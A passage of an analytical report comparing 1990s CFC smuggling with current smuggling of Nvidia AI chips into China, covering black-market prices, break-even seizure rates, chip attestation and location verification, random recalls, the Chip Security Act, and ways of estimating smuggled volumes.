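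The mark-up on chips has changed a great deal. In 2024 there was little sign of one, at least in the rental market. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese data centres charged $6 an hour for a server with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, against about $10 in the United States. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters that a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025. That was roughly $585,000, against an American price of about $500,000. At that mark-up of 17 per cent, smugglers would break even if officers stopped 15 per cent of shipments, so the trade would have lost money at one shipment in six, even before transport costs.

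By the end of April 2026 the price had risen to about $1 million in China and $550,000 in America, so the break-even rate was 45 per cent. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*, which summarises a later Financial Times report, gives prices of more than $1.1 million in China and about $400,000 in America. Those prices give a break-even rate of 64 per cent, but using Reuters' American price of $550,000 would lower it to 50 per cent.

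The biggest price jump came in the autumn. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) cites a Washington Post investigation that found eight-chip servers selling in China for $3 million to $3.4 million, up from $2 million two months earlier. The same server sold for $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the Chinese price at five to six times the American one. At these prices, the break-even rate is 80 to 85 per cent, not far below Taifun's.

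The November figure calls for caution because it is what vendors asked, which may be more than buyers paid. Several middlemen probably share the markup, and the first of them may have paid more than the normal American price to get servers without awkward questions. Rents also cast doubt on the figure. Pan and colleagues reported that renting in China cost as much as 190,000 yuan a month in April. If that was for one server, a machine bought for $3 million would take nine years to earn back its price at that rate, so either rents have since risen steeply or few people are paying $3 million. But even at September's $2 million, the break-even rate would be at least 70 per cent.

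Enforcement was one cause of the increase. The Reuters sources said supplies dried up after prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder in March, just as demand from Chinese technology companies was growing. Outside China, the November rule on remote access seems to have freed up chips. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. Data centres in Asia were also looking for American tenants, and rents had dipped. If that continues, chips may become easier for smugglers to buy abroad while growing scarcer in China.

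The high price in Shenzhen is therefore a sign that the controls are making chips harder to get, but it also raises the profit for anyone who can still deliver them. A seizure rate that would have made smuggling unprofitable in late 2025 would now only reduce its profits.

### What a fine adds

A fine makes each seizure more expensive for the smuggler. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that several cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. One smuggler in those cases reportedly handled an order of servers with 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A $200 million fine on that order would be about 1.67 times the sale price. Because the formula divides by S + F, a fine in that proportion cuts any break-even rate to three-eighths of what it would be without a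 fine. The table applies this ratio to both trades and leaves out other costs.

| Goods | Bought for | Sold for | Break-even rate, no fine | Break-even rate, with fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 in the EU, 1990s | $2 per kg | $35 per kg | 94% | 35% |
| CFC-12 sold as HFC-134a | $40 per cylinder | $90 per cylinder | 56% | 21% |
| Chip at an assumed 50% mark-up | $100 | $150 | 33% | 12.5% |
| B300 server, late 2025 | $500,000 | $585,000 | 15% | 5% |
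| B300 server, April 2026 | $550,000 | $1 million | 45% | 17% |
| B300 server, November 2026 | $500,000–600,000 | $3–3.4 million | 80–85% | 30–32% |

With such a fine, stopping one shipment in three would have made even Taifun's trade barely worthwhile. But the calculation assumes that every seizure leads to the full penalty. If only one in ten did, the fine would lower the break-even rate for a chip at a 50 per cent mark-up only from 33 to 29 per cent. A smuggler who is out of reach in Hong Kong, or whose company has no assets, may pay nothing. However, prosecutors can also pursue smugglers for shipments that arrived safely, which would lower the break-even rate further.

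The authorities face well-funded smugglers. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in three reported cases, while BIS had an annual budget of $55 million for enforcing all its export controls.

### Who pays for a lost shipment

The formula assumes that smugglers buy the goods with their own money. In the chip trade the customer may have paid already. If the smuggler has received a deposit D and can keep it when officers seize the goods, the condition becomes:

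p < (S − B − C) / (S − D + F)

If a chip sells at a 50 per cent mark-up, a deposit of half the sale price raises the break-even seizure rate from 33 to 67 per cent, again ignoring fines and other costs. Once the deposit covers the full price the smuggler paid for the chip, the break-even rate is 100 per cent, so seizures alone can't make the smuggler lose money.

Some of the court cases suggest arrangements of this kind. The transfers from China to Hsu and the Malaysian shipping companies' payments to Lui's firm may have been advances, though it is not clear how much was paid before delivery or whether it was refundable. In the Thai case, the defendant Tommy Shad English sent the server company over $20 million in January 2024 as part payment for the order of 750 servers, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.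 That was about 12 per cent of the price, but the department does not say whose money it was. Matthew Kelly's draft message seeking front companies mentioned "millions of dollars in profits per order". A front company that takes a fee and puts up no money of its own would lose little financially from a seizure, though it could still face legal consequences.

CFC exporters could also pass the risk on to their buyers. The head of Ningbo Sino-Resource told Environmental Investigation Agency investigators posing as customers that "you are taking a small risk to earn big profits". His company, which had offered CFC-12 for $2.45 a kilogram in 1997, would earn much less per container than the European importer, but it would presumably be paid before the gas reached European customs.

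A buyer who pays in advance makes a similar calculation. If a server is worth V to the buyer and costs S whether or not it arrives, buying is worthwhile only if the seizure rate is below 1 − S/V. Someone who pays $3 million for a server worth $4 million can have up to one in four seized without losing money overall. For the buyer and the smuggler together, the limit is 1 − B/V, because the price between them only affects how they divide the gain. A Chinese AI company that badly needs computing power might therefore keep ordering at seizure rates that would put an independent trader out of business. Seizures still deny the company those servers, but in such cases fines and prison sentences probably do more to deter the smuggler.

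### Demand for an old gas and for new chips

V also depends on how long people will need the goods and what else they could use. In the United States, the main customers for CFC-12 were the owners of some 80 million older cars, whose air conditioners needed new gas every two or three years. Cars built after 1993 used other refrigerants, so the number of customers could only fall. Many owners had little reason to switch early. According to Sheff, a refill cost up to $200 and converting a car to another gas could cost $1,000. That would pay for five refills, enough for 10 to 15 years, and many of the cars would have been scrapped by then. Still, the cost of conversion set a rough limit on what a smuggler's customers would pay.

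Demand for AI chips is growing. Pan and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley note in which several Chinese developers reported that use of their models had risen as much as six- or sevenfold between December 2025 and February and March 2026. Buyers who cannot get the best chips are bidding for weaker ones. OODA Loop reports that the price of Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation chip also barred from export to China, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that servers with A100 chips, by then five years old, tripled in price to as much as $82,000.

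Substitutes may eventually limit these prices, as conversion did for CFC-12. Semafor reports that some of China's biggest technology companies were rushing to buy Huawei's chips after a new AI model suggested that the chips could perform very well. Legal imports of the H200 would also help buyers, and Pan and colleagues cite uncertainty about these imports as one reason the B300's price rose. The US government could therefore reduce smugglers' profits by licensing more chips, if China admitted them, but Chinese companies would then get more of the computing power it set out to deny them.

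A successful delivery also matters for longer with AI servers than with CFCs. CFC-12 leaked out of old air conditioners, so drivers had to buy it again and smugglers had to keep getting past customs. A server only has to be smuggled once and can then work for years. Nvidia says it does not support diverted systems and calls diversion "a recipe for failure", but the prices of old A100s suggest that buyers expect their machines to last. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found that independent repair shops in China even salvage components from dead chips. Smuggled servers therefore accumulate, and a B300 that gets through in 2026 could still be running models in 2031.

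## Which is easier to trace, a gas or a chip?

Chips are far easier to trace than CFCs in principle, because each chip's identity can be verified. Investigators also have a long time to find a smuggled server, since it can run for years. Smuggled CFC-12 soon disappeared into car air conditioners, and nobody could then tell it from other CFC-12. But locating all the chips takes records, servers and inspectors, and the US government has few of these so far.

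### Why a gas has no identity

All CFC-12 is the same chemical, whoever made it. If a wholesaler pumps a legal batch and a smuggled batch into one tank, no test can tell which gas came from which batch. Ordinary trade mixes gas at every step. An 18-tonne bulk tank fills about 1,300 ordinary cylinders, and a mechanic uses one cylinder for perhaps a dozen cars, each of which still holds some of its old gas. A mark on the tank doesn't help trace the cylinders unless everyone who fills one keeps honest records.

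Customs officers can at least test what type of gas they have. The cheapest tool is a pressure gauge, since a liquefied gas in a closed cylinder settles at a pressure that depends on the substance and the temperature. Smugglers often labelled CFC-12 as HCFC-22 or HFC-134a. At 25°C, CFC-12 has a pressure of about 6.5 bar and HCFC-22 about 10.4, so a gauge can tell them apart. But HFC-134a is at about 6.7 bar, and misjudging the temperature by one degree would hide the difference. Portable identifiers work better. They measure which wavelengths of infrared light a sample absorbs, and show within minutes how much of each common refrigerant it contains. They could have exposed most of the false labels that CFC smugglers used, if the officer sampled the right cylinder.

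A refrigerant identifier is much less useful when the gas matches its label. Once rich countries had banned new CFC-12, finding any was suspicious in itself. HFCs are instead under quotas, so HFC-134a is legal only if its importer has a quota, which no instrument can detect. Chip inspectors have the same problem with the H200, because examining the chip doesn't show whether its export was authorized.

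Purity helped expose Taifun, but it is only a hint about a gas's history. Reclamation plants can clean used gas to the same purity standard as new gas, so a pure sample may be genuinely recycled. Someone may also have contaminated new gas on purpose to make it look used.

### Marking the cylinder and the paperwork

Since nobody can mark the gas, regulators have tried to control its packaging. Smugglers favour disposable cylinders, which are light, cheap and scrapped when empty. A refillable cylinder costs more and has to go back to the supplier, who therefore has a reason to record who has it. In 2007 the European Union banned the sale of HFCs in disposable cylinders. Inspectors could then spot a banned cylinder by sight, without testing the gas, but the ban did not help them detect smuggled gas in refillable cylinders.

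The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) planned to go further. Its 2021 rule set dates for ending the use of disposable HFC cylinders and required a QR code on every container, phased in from 2025. Scanning the code would have brought up a database entry showing what the container held and where the gas came from. A company filling small cylinders from a large tank would have needed new codes for them, and a garage could have scanned a cylinder before buying it. A dishonest dealer might still have pumped smuggled gas into a coded cylinder, but would have risked selling more gas than the database showed coming in.

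The system never started because distributors, contractors and a cylinder manufacturer sued, and in June 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down both the cylinder ban and the codes. In a 2020 law, Congress had told the EPA to phase down HFCs by issuing a shrinking number of allowances. The judges held that the law gave the agency no power to dictate the type of cylinder or to track containers. They ruled only on the EPA's authority, not on whether the codes would have reduced smuggling, so the best-developed plan for tracing a refrigerant remains untested.

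Germany relied on paperwork instead. Since August 2021, anyone supplying HFCs there has had to pass on proof that the gas entered the EU market under a quota. A buyer without that proof can no longer plausibly claim ignorance. A survey of garages in the state of Hessen found that about 25 per cent of their HFC-134a was illegal, a figure that inspectors could hardly have reached with gas identifiers alone. But nothing ties the document to the gas. A dealer with genuine papers for one tonne could use them to sell two, and an inspector would have to add up the dealer's sales to notice.

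Tracing chips through paperwork has the same weakness. Avellar and Grunewald describe a check in which auditors pick exported chips at random and follow them through contracts, shipping records and warehouse receipts to the final data centre. They rate its likely effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure companies. It would mainly catch unsophisticated offenders and confirm that American firms are not selling directly to forbidden customers. But auditors can compare a chip's papers with something in the chip itself, which they can't do with gas.

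### What a chip can prove about itself

Each AI chip has a serial number, which is useful for keeping records but is weak proof of identity, as the dummy servers with transferred stickers showed. A secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer builds into each chip provides better evidence. The chip uses this key to prove its identity, which is called attestation. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its secret key to return a digital signature on that number. The computer then checks the signature against the public key that the manufacturer has on file for that chip. The secret key never leaves the chip, and a recording of an old answer won't work because the random number is new each time.

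A dummy server has no such key, and relabeling a genuine chip does not change its key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers for quick screening and attestation for confirmation, since attestation takes longer and requires the chip to be running.

The method depends on how well the key is protected. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chips should only have to be built so that tampering leaves traces, not so that tampering is impossible. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. It seems reasonable for the chip trade, because having to break into thousands of chips one by one would greatly raise a smuggler's costs. A government with its own laboratories is harder to guard against, and Ansari treats commercial evaders, well-funded private groups and states as separate threats.

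Attestation also doesn't show where a chip is or who owns it. According to Ansari, export controls rely on officials being able to check on users after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but the controls themselves provide no means of doing either.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification combines attestation with a stopwatch. Avellar and Grunewald set out what chip makers, exporters and officials would have to do, and the process would run roughly as follows:

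1. The chip maker issues a software update that lets the chip answer timed challenges and keeps its key secure.
2. The chip maker sets up "landmark" servers at known places, in or near the main data-centre hubs.
3. BIS asks the exporter or the owner to have a particular chip contact the nearest landmark.
4. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts timing. The chip signs the number and returns it.
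5. The landmark checks the signature and converts the time into a maximum distance, which officials compare with the chip's declared location.

The conversion relies on the speed of light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways. If the answer takes t milliseconds, then:

maximum distance = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t kilometres

A chip that answers after 10 milliseconds is therefore at most about 1,000 kilometres away, and probably a good deal closer, because cables do not run straight and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over fibre. An answer within 10 milliseconds would rule out mainland China, but not Malaysia or much of Indonesia.

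A slow answer proves little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a failed test only gives investigators a reason to look further. Landmarks would also have to be much closer to chips near the Chinese border. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a limit of 1,000 kilometres would be useless there. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the formula, placing a chip within 20 miles requires an answer within about a third of a millisecond.

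Satellite positioning would locate a chip more precisely than timing, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that timing is accurate enough for export controls and harder to fake. Engineers have built a rudimentary version of timing-based verification for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has been developing its own.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Running the landmark servers for a year would cost about as much as one to four smuggled B300 machines at the prices vendors in Shenzhen were asking in November 2026. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* is less encouraging and calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". It also recommends physical inspections to follow up leads, and BIS would have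 to find inspectors to do them.

The system's largest gap is diversion during shipping or storage, because landmarks can't locate a chip until someone switches it on. In the Super Micro case, landmarks would have recorded nothing while the logistics firm was allegedly repacking servers for China, or afterwards if the new owners kept the machines from responding. But officials could treat a missing response as a warning if they knew which chips to expect and had set a date for the first check. Without a date, they couldn't tell a stolen chip from one waiting in a warehouse for a new building to open.

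Even after installation, some evaders may be able to distort the timings or compromise a landmark server. CSET believes the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention, but still expects it to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. CSET judged timed checks backed by physical inspections the most robust method available.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It uses operating data from the servers as well as communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU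 Smuggling* (2026).

The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, a useful trial, but by the end of May BIS had approved licences for more than eight times as many chips for China alone. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so it would presumably not cover a front company that buys a few dozen servers from a reseller and claims to be a property business.

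### Registries and random recalls

An inspector who finds 500 chips in a data centre learns little without knowing how many should be there. BIS has partial records from licence applications and export filings, which show how many chips a company has received over time but not how many it still has. The general record-keeping rules do not require stock lists, though one group of pre-approved data centres must keep them and report twice a year.

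A chip registry would fill the gap by recording each chip's serial number, owner and location. Everyone who sold or moved a chip would have to update it. Officials could then look for contradictions, such as two companies reporting the same chip or a buyer purchasing more chips than its building could hold. The registry would also help with location verification by supplying each chip's declared location and showing which chips had never made contact, so IAPS recommends combining the two.

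The EPA's QR-code database would have done a similar job for refrigerants, but less reliably, because a QR code identifies only the cylinder, whose contents can be changed, while a chip's key identifies the chip itself. A chip registry would still depend on people reporting sales honestly, especially after the chips had left the United States. Avellar and Grunewald would like it to cover re-exports from third countries, but doubt that all the resellers and governments involved would cooperate. CSET recommends that one body (BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party) remain responsible for knowing where each chip ought to be, however often it changes hands.

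A registry would also allow random return requests. BIS would draw serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would check that each chip was genuine and send it back. The short deadline would leave little time to fetch a chip from another country, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring a courier such as DHL or FedEx to document where the parcel was sent from. If a chip failed to arrive, an investigation would follow.

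A small sample can reveal a large theft. Suppose that 10 per cent of a company's chips are gone. The chance that a chip drawn at random is still there is 0.9, and the chance that 30 in a row are all there is 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 4 per cent. Recalling 30 chips therefore exposes at least one missing chip with a probability of:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

The result depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet.

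| Share of chips missing | Chance that 10 recalls expose it | Chance that 30 recalls expose it | Recalls needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 299 |

Recalling randomly chosen chips would expose a front company that has passed on everything it bought with a single request, but it works badly against a real data centre that quietly sells a few machines. One per cent of 10,000 chips is 100 chips, enough for 12 eight-chip servers, which could have fetched more than $36 million in Shenzhen in November. Thirty recalls would miss the loss about three times in four, but repeating them every month for a year would raise the chance of detecting it to 97 per cent.

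The burden on owners depends on how many chips they have. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. At that rate, a company with 2,000 chips replaces nine a year, and they conclude that recalls would add only a small fraction to this work. That is true for a very large fleet, or if BIS requests only a few chips from each of many owners. But a sample of 30 from a fleet of 2,000 would raise the number of chips the company has to remove that year from nine to 39. BIS could lend replacements while the originals were away.

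Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a switched serial number, so the paper suggests starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. It rates both recalls and physical inspections as highly effective, but CSET considers inspection by post less robust than timed checks. Nobody has yet used the method to enforce export controls, so both judgements are untested.

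A recall would not work for refrigerants, because a dealer who had sold a smuggled cylinder of HFC-134a could send in any other cylinder of the gas, and no laboratory could prove that it was a different one.

### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal for making such checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, his version required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These might include regular check-ins with a server. The bill also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

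The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed its own version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main terms. Within a year after the Act became law, the Commerce Secretary would have to ensure that every covered chip sent to or moved within a foreign country had a mechanism for reliably checking whether someone had diverted it. The duty would apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and would cover only techniques that are feasible when the Act passes.

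The committee's text does not require tracking, although the bill is often described as a tracking law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, written assurances from companies and timed signals as methods the Commerce Department could choose from. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, points out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or unannounced. The criticism is fair, given that the alleged Super Micro conspirators had time to prepare dummy servers before an officer arrived. A department that wanted to do little could probably meet the Act's terms with scheduled visits. However, CSET sees a case for flexibility at the start, so that companies can test different methods before BIS settles on one.

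By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In November it was one of three chip bills lawmakers were considering for the package. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three export-control bills. The best known would bar sales of B300-generation chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act was probably another, but congressional leaders had not released the package's text as of 4 December, so its inclusion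 and final wording were uncertain.

The court struck down the EPA's QR codes because Congress had not authorised them, but the Chip Security Act, if it passes, would order the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms. Companies could still challenge the details, but they would find it hard to argue that Congress had never considered tracking.

Supporters of the Act first argue that BIS has little ability to track chips. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that the agency has no reliable way of knowing where chips go after the first export. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that BIS lacks the resources to follow them through a supply chain that spans many companies and countries. Automatic checks would let the agency send its few inspectors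 to the most suspicious sites. Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

The chip industry has questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia never put that in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. But it has since made a location tool compulsory for some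 foreign customers, which makes it hard to argue that the technology is infeasible. The cost estimates are also small for a company that sold $2.4 billion of chips to China in a single quarter, though they leave out the inspections needed to follow up on failed checks.

Nvidia's objections about security are more serious. In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, it argued that building hidden access or remote off-switches into chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. A timed check needs neither, since the chip only has to sign a number and send it back. Still, an attacker may try to exploit any new channel into a chip, and Avellar and Grunewald would minimize the channel's connection to the rest of the chip.

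Distrust is harder to resolve by technical means. A foreign bank or ministry may not want its computers reporting to a server run under American rules, even if they report very little, and may look for another supplier. CSIS raises the same concern. Customers have installed Fleet Intelligence on 100,000 chips, which suggests that many do not mind, but Nvidia launched it as an optional tool. The new requirement will better show how customers react when they have no choice. CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This might also reassure customers who trust neither Nvidia nor the US government with the data.

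Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different objection, that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks can make physical smuggling harder, but to detect hidden ownership and renting, officials still have to examine the data centre's owners and customers.

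## Can anyone tell how much is getting through?

Nobody has a reliable total for either trade. Estimates of CFC smuggling in the mid-1990s differ by a factor of about two, and the high end of the newest estimate for chips is more than five times the low end. CFCs eventually leak into the air, where scientists can measure them, but there is no similar check for chips.

### Why seizures are a poor measure

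American agencies seized 900 tonnes of CFCs between 1998 and mid-2003, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. That figure depends on both how much smugglers moved and what share of it officers caught. Smugglers could have moved 4,500 tonnes if officers caught 20 per cent of it, or 18,000 tonnes if they caught 5 per cent.

A rise in seizures is just as ambiguous. *ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006) reports that Thailand's seizures of ozone-depleting substances grew about thirteenfold in a year, from 7 tonnes in 2004. Smuggling may have surged, or customs officers may have started looking for it. VASA's *Huge illegal ozone-depleting substance haul* (2015) cites UN figures of more than 1,300 tonnes seized worldwide between September 2012 and April 2014, but nobody had a current estimate of the whole trade to compare them with.

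US officials once gave figures for both. Minnesota Daily's *Government cracks down CFC smuggling* reports that they had confiscated 1.5 million pounds of CFCs to date and believed that 20 million pounds, about 9,000 tonnes, had crossed the border illegally in the previous year alone. On those figures, they were catching at most 7.5 per cent, far below the 94 per cent at which Taifun would have stopped covering the cost of its gas. But that percentage is only as reliable as the 20 million pound estimate, which had to come from something other than seizures.

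For chips, court cases are more useful than seizures for estimating how much is getting through. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deliveries. In Operation Gatekeeper, the guilty pleas covered about three times the value of what the authorities seized.

### Estimates of the CFC trade

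Analysts made one estimate of Europe's illegal CFC trade by subtracting the legal supply (permitted production, stockpiles and recycled gas) from total sales. They estimated total sales by scaling up those of the Dehon Group, which handled about a third of the European CFC business. According to Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes*, the remainder was about 8,000 tonnes in 1995 and 6,500 in 1996. This method is error-prone because the result is a small difference between two large numbers. If, say, Europeans bought 30,000 tonnes and the legal supply was 22,000, overestimating sales by 10 per cent would raise the estimate of illegal trade from 8,000 tonnes to 11,000. Other industry analysts put the European black market at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year.

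US authorities estimated that smugglers brought in 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1994–95. A private group estimated up to 22,000 tons a year, or a third of American sales. *CFCs Exported Legally, but Smuggled In* (Roanoke Times, September 1995) reported the private group's estimate and said the federal government had no current estimate of its own.

Brack and colleagues put worldwide smuggling at up to 20,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s, worth $150 million to $300 million. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, an industry fact sheet, gives up to 38,000 tons, and the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Tracing suspicious shipments of ozone-depleting Substances* gives 40,000 tonnes for the late 1990s. The choice of regional figures may explain much of the difference. The highest figures for Europe and the United States add up to about 40,000 tonnes, and the lower ones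 to roughly 20,000.

By 2005 the usual estimate was that CFC smuggling amounted to 10 to 20 per cent of legitimate trade, or 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes a year. Brack and colleagues pieced this together from scattered evidence. Philippine officials thought that 15 to 20 per cent of the CFCs shipped to their country in 2002 had arrived without permits. Smugglers had taken about 900 tonnes into India in a year. Statements by seven Chinese companies to undercover investigators suggested that together they were illegally exporting more than 8,000 tonnes a year.

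The percentage is less reliable than it looks. The range of 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes is 10 to 20 per cent of the 70,000 tonnes of CFCs produced worldwide in 2004. Countries recorded only 37,000 tonnes of imports that year, so smuggling would have equalled 19 to 37 per cent of recorded imports. The seven Chinese companies' claims alone would also exceed 7,000 tonnes, so either the companies were boasting, which is quite possible, or the bottom of the range was too low.

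### Comparing two countries' records

A cross-border sale should appear twice in official statistics, as one country's export and another's import. Mirror statistics compare the two entries. If China records 1,000 tonnes of CFC exports to a neighbour that records only 400 tonnes of imports from China, 600 tonnes may have been smuggled in.

A 2005 UNEP study found gaps of up to 2,000 tonnes a year between the records of trading partners in the Asia–Pacific region. In some cases the unreported imports exceeded 70 per cent of the importing country's consumption. Brack and colleagues warn that bad record-keeping could also explain the gaps, and the world totals they publish support this. If every country kept perfect records, the two columns below would nearly match.

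| Year | Recorded CFC exports (tonnes) | Recorded CFC imports (tonnes) | Exports minus imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 89,301 | 88,094 | 1,207 |
| 1998 | 73,726 | 79,325 | −5,599 |
| 1999 | 91,913 | 74,642 | 17,271 |
| 2000 | 79,704 | 74,022 | 5,682 |
| 2001 | 67,639 | 63,217 | 4,422 |
| 2002 | 60,494 | 53,198 | 7,296 |
| 2003 | 53,971 | 48,021 | 5,950 |
| 2004 | 49,484 | 37,415 | 12,069 |

In 2004 countries recorded 12,000 tonnes more CFC exports than imports, a gap that happens to fall within the estimate for smuggling. But in 1998 they recorded more imports than exports, the opposite of what smuggling past an importer's customs would produce. For HCFCs the gap in 2004 was 79,000 tonnes, about twice the highest estimate of CFC smuggling at its peak. Goods still at sea on 31 December, wrong customs codes and cargo in transit can all distort the figures.

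Other comparisons gave clearer warnings. The Independent reported that in the mid-1990s the European Commission allowed Britain to import 500 tonnes of CFCs from Russia in one year, but British trade statistics showed 3,800 tonnes arriving in the first six months. Nepal declared imports of 420 tonnes between early 1999 and mid-2000, although it used only about 50 tonnes a year. That surplus was still less than half of the 880 tonnes that smugglers are thought to have carried into India over the same period. Comparing export and import records also fails when a trader declares CFC-12 as HCFC-22 in both countries, because the records match.

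Trade statistics can also give a first warning about chips. Malaysia imported $2.74 billion worth of the kind of processors used for AI in April 2025, 3,400 per cent more than in April 2023, according to Taiwanese data in Notebookcheck's *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny*. Malaysia was also building data centres, so the figures are a reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling. Shipments out of Malaysia are harder to detect because smugglers may declare servers as generic computer parts.

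### What the air showed about CFC-11

CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, survives in the atmosphere for about 50 years on average, and winds spread it around the world. A modest number of monitoring stations can therefore measure the total, and simple accounting gives the emissions:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

Around 2010 the air held about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11. The gas lasts 52 years on average, so about 105,000 tonnes broke down each year. If the total fell by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have been about 55,000 tonnes.

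Those emissions should have declined, because countries reported making almost no CFC-11 and the old foam was gradually running out of gas. But in May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen. After 2012 they were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in the previous decade, an increase of 25 per cent. The most likely explanation was undeclared new production. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11.

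Stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of eastern China, helped to locate the source. In 2019 Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Large parts of the world had no stations close enough to identify the rest.

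China stepped up inspections, and global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. The system had worked, but almost six years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and the first publication. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal trade in refrigerants* puts emissions from the illegal production and use in China at 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes over 2012–19. The range is wide because scientists can measure what is in the air but have to estimate how much old foam would have leaked anyway.

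Atmospheric measurements would also have been little help in catching the smugglers of the 1990s. A tonne of legally made CFC-12 adds the same amount to the global total whether it leaks in Mexico or is smuggled to Texas and leaks there. Measurements could reveal secret production once legal production had almost stopped, but they were far less suited to detecting the diversion of legally made CFCs. Chip smuggling is also diversion, so even a perfect count of the world's chips would not reveal it without data on where the chips are.

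### Estimates of the chip trade

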